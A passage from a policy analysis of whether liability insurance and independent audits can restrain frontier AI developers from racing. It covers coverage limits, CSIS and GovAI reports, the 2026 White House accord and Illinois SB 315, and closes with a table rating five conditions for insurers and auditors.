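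The coverage limits are also small. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. Both are below the roughly $100 million at which, according to Trout's contacts, insurers start giving policies much more attention.

### Does missing insurance slow adoption?

CSIS is mainly concerned that insurance exclusions will discourage businesses from using AI. Many companies refuse to buy from suppliers that can't prove they are insured, so a business that loses cover can in effect lose permission to operate. CSIS calls this regulation by withdrawal, because insurers refuse to cover an activity instead of stating the precautions that would make it insurable.

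There is clearer evidence that companies want AI cover than that they are adopting AI more slowly. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, over 90% said they needed cover designed for AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But most existing policies still appear to cover AI, so CSIS's warning is a forecast about what will happen as companies renew them.

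Slower adoption wouldn't necessarily make each deployed system safer. Suppose a lack of insurance halves the developers' earnings, and also halves the probability of an accident because fewer people use their systems. Without liability, going fast still pays more than being careful, so both developers go fast. The expected harm to the public falls from 8 to 4, and the social total rises from −2 to −1. But the social total when both developers are careful falls from 10 to 5, so society loses part of the benefit of safe AI and the race continues.

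China is using insurance to speed up AI adoption. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines that name AI as a priority for specialised insurance and dedicated reserves against losses. The policies could encourage both adoption and safety if they reward careful testing, but if the government keeps them cheap for everyone, they will have the same problem as a flat premium, which doesn't reward careful testing.

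### What could change by 2030

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the research centre GovAI, estimates that insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates. It lists eight things insurers would need: incident data, catastrophe models, safety standards, suitable contracts, and better ways to select customers, set prices, monitor risks and handle claims.

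Most of these would help insurers distinguish careful customers from careless ones. None would by itself make a developer's insurance policy public or require its rivals to buy one. The estimate also concerns AI agents in general. GovAI treats the most extreme dangers separately, including help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, and suggests the special arrangements described earlier for them.

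The date looks optimistic given that cyber insurance took about 20 years to become a standard product. GovAI itself warns that AI is becoming harder to insure, because agents' abilities seem to be growing faster than their reliability. Raising OpenAI's reported limit from $300 million to $2 billion would be an almost sevenfold increase.

CSIS makes four recommendations to speed up the process. The cheapest is a national database of AI incidents, modelled on American aviation's confidential system for reporting safety problems. CSIS also wants state and federal officials to work together before the exclusions become standard, and Congress to prepare support for losses too large for private insurers. Finally, it recommends that governments license independent verifiers and develop standards for them to check companies against, which would let insurers base prices on more than a customer's own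 account of its precautions.

### Policies that rivals can't read

Outsiders normally can't check what a developer's insurance policy requires. The signed contracts are generally not public, so Leung and colleagues relied on public descriptions. The Financial Times learned OpenAI's coverage limit from people familiar with the policy. Anthropic has reportedly warned about the size of its cover, but a rival would need to know whether cutting tests raises the premium and how much of each loss Anthropic must bear.

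Rivals can sometimes guess hidden terms from what insurers usually demand. This only works when those demands are standard, and in AI insurance they aren't yet. One insurer may exclude AI entirely, another may ask detailed questions about safety, and a third may cover AI at no extra charge.

The terms can also change when a policy is renewed. An insurer that already has permission to exclude AI can do so then, and a developer may move to an insurer that asks fewer questions. Because the signed policy is private, the parties can keep an amendment private too. A rival that slowed down because it believed an insurer was restraining its competitor might not find out that the restraint had ended.

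Requiring insurance by law could deal with several of these weaknesses. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. CSIS objects that nuclear accidents happen at a small number of known sites under one regulator, whereas a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses. This makes it harder to define an insured accident and to divide its cost. The objection is weaker against the requirement itself, because only a few companies build frontier models and a regulator could easily identify them.

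### Auditors under the White House accord

Plans for auditing are further advanced. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should control its models' risks, have an internal team check those controls, and have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether they work. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

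Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has agreed to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. The minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027. The companies must therefore hire auditors before they have to finish the standards that the auditors will presumably check, and they have set no date for completing an audit.

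Because each developer hires its own auditor, the auditor depends on that developer for its fee. The reported terms don't tie the fee to later accidents or to the accuracy of the auditor's findings, and they don't provide for a second team to repeat any tests. This arrangement resembles the old system in Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their auditors and most violations went unreported.

If the board committee chose the auditor and set the fee, managers under pressure to launch would have less influence. But the committee would still serve the company, which loses customers if a rival launches first. A public body could be more independent. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI. Such a board could assign auditors to companies and pay them from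 a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. Microsoft, Amazon and China's AI developers have not signed it. Each company's audit reports go to its own board committee, so a rival may know that the company has an auditor without knowing what the auditor found. That makes the audit a poor way to reassure a competitor that would slow down only if it saw others do the same.

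Illinois will replace part of this voluntary system with a legal duty. SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A covered developer won't be able to drop its audits even if a rival is catching up. But a legal duty to hold yearly audits didn't make them accurate in Gujarat, and audits in Illinois could also be inaccurate if developers choose and pay their own auditors.

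Insurers could correct some of these weaknesses by hiring the auditors themselves, as Weil proposes. But the reported terms of the accord don't even require companies to share audits with insurers, and the low limits on current cover give insurers little reason to pay for thorough audits.

### The five conditions today

The table applies the conditions to insurers and auditors of frontier developers as of December 2026.

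| Condition | Insurers | Auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Enough money at stake | **Partly met.** OpenAI's reported cover of $300 million is substantial, but a severe accident could cost far more, and courts haven't settled what developers owe. | **Not met.** No reported term makes an auditor lose money if it misses a danger. |
| Price or pay follows care | **Partly met.** A few specialists assess the AI systems they insure, but insurers can't yet judge how carefully a developer tested a frontier model. | **Not met.** Developers hire the auditors, and no reported term links pay to accuracy or accidents. |
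| Rivals can see the contract | **Not met.** Signed policies are generally private, and the market has no standard terms from which rivals could guess their content. | **Partly met.** The promise to hire auditors is public, but the auditors report to each company's own board. |
| No quiet rewriting | **Not met.** The parties can change terms at renewal or amend a private policy without telling rivals. | **Not met.** The accord has no legal force. From 2028, Illinois will prevent the developers it covers from dropping audits, which doesn't by itself fix the auditor's terms. |
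| Similar terms bind rivals | **Not met.** Each developer decides how much cover to buy and on what terms. | **Partly met.** Six companies made the same voluntary promise, but some competitors didn't. Illinois will make yearly audits compulsory for large frontier developers in 2028. |
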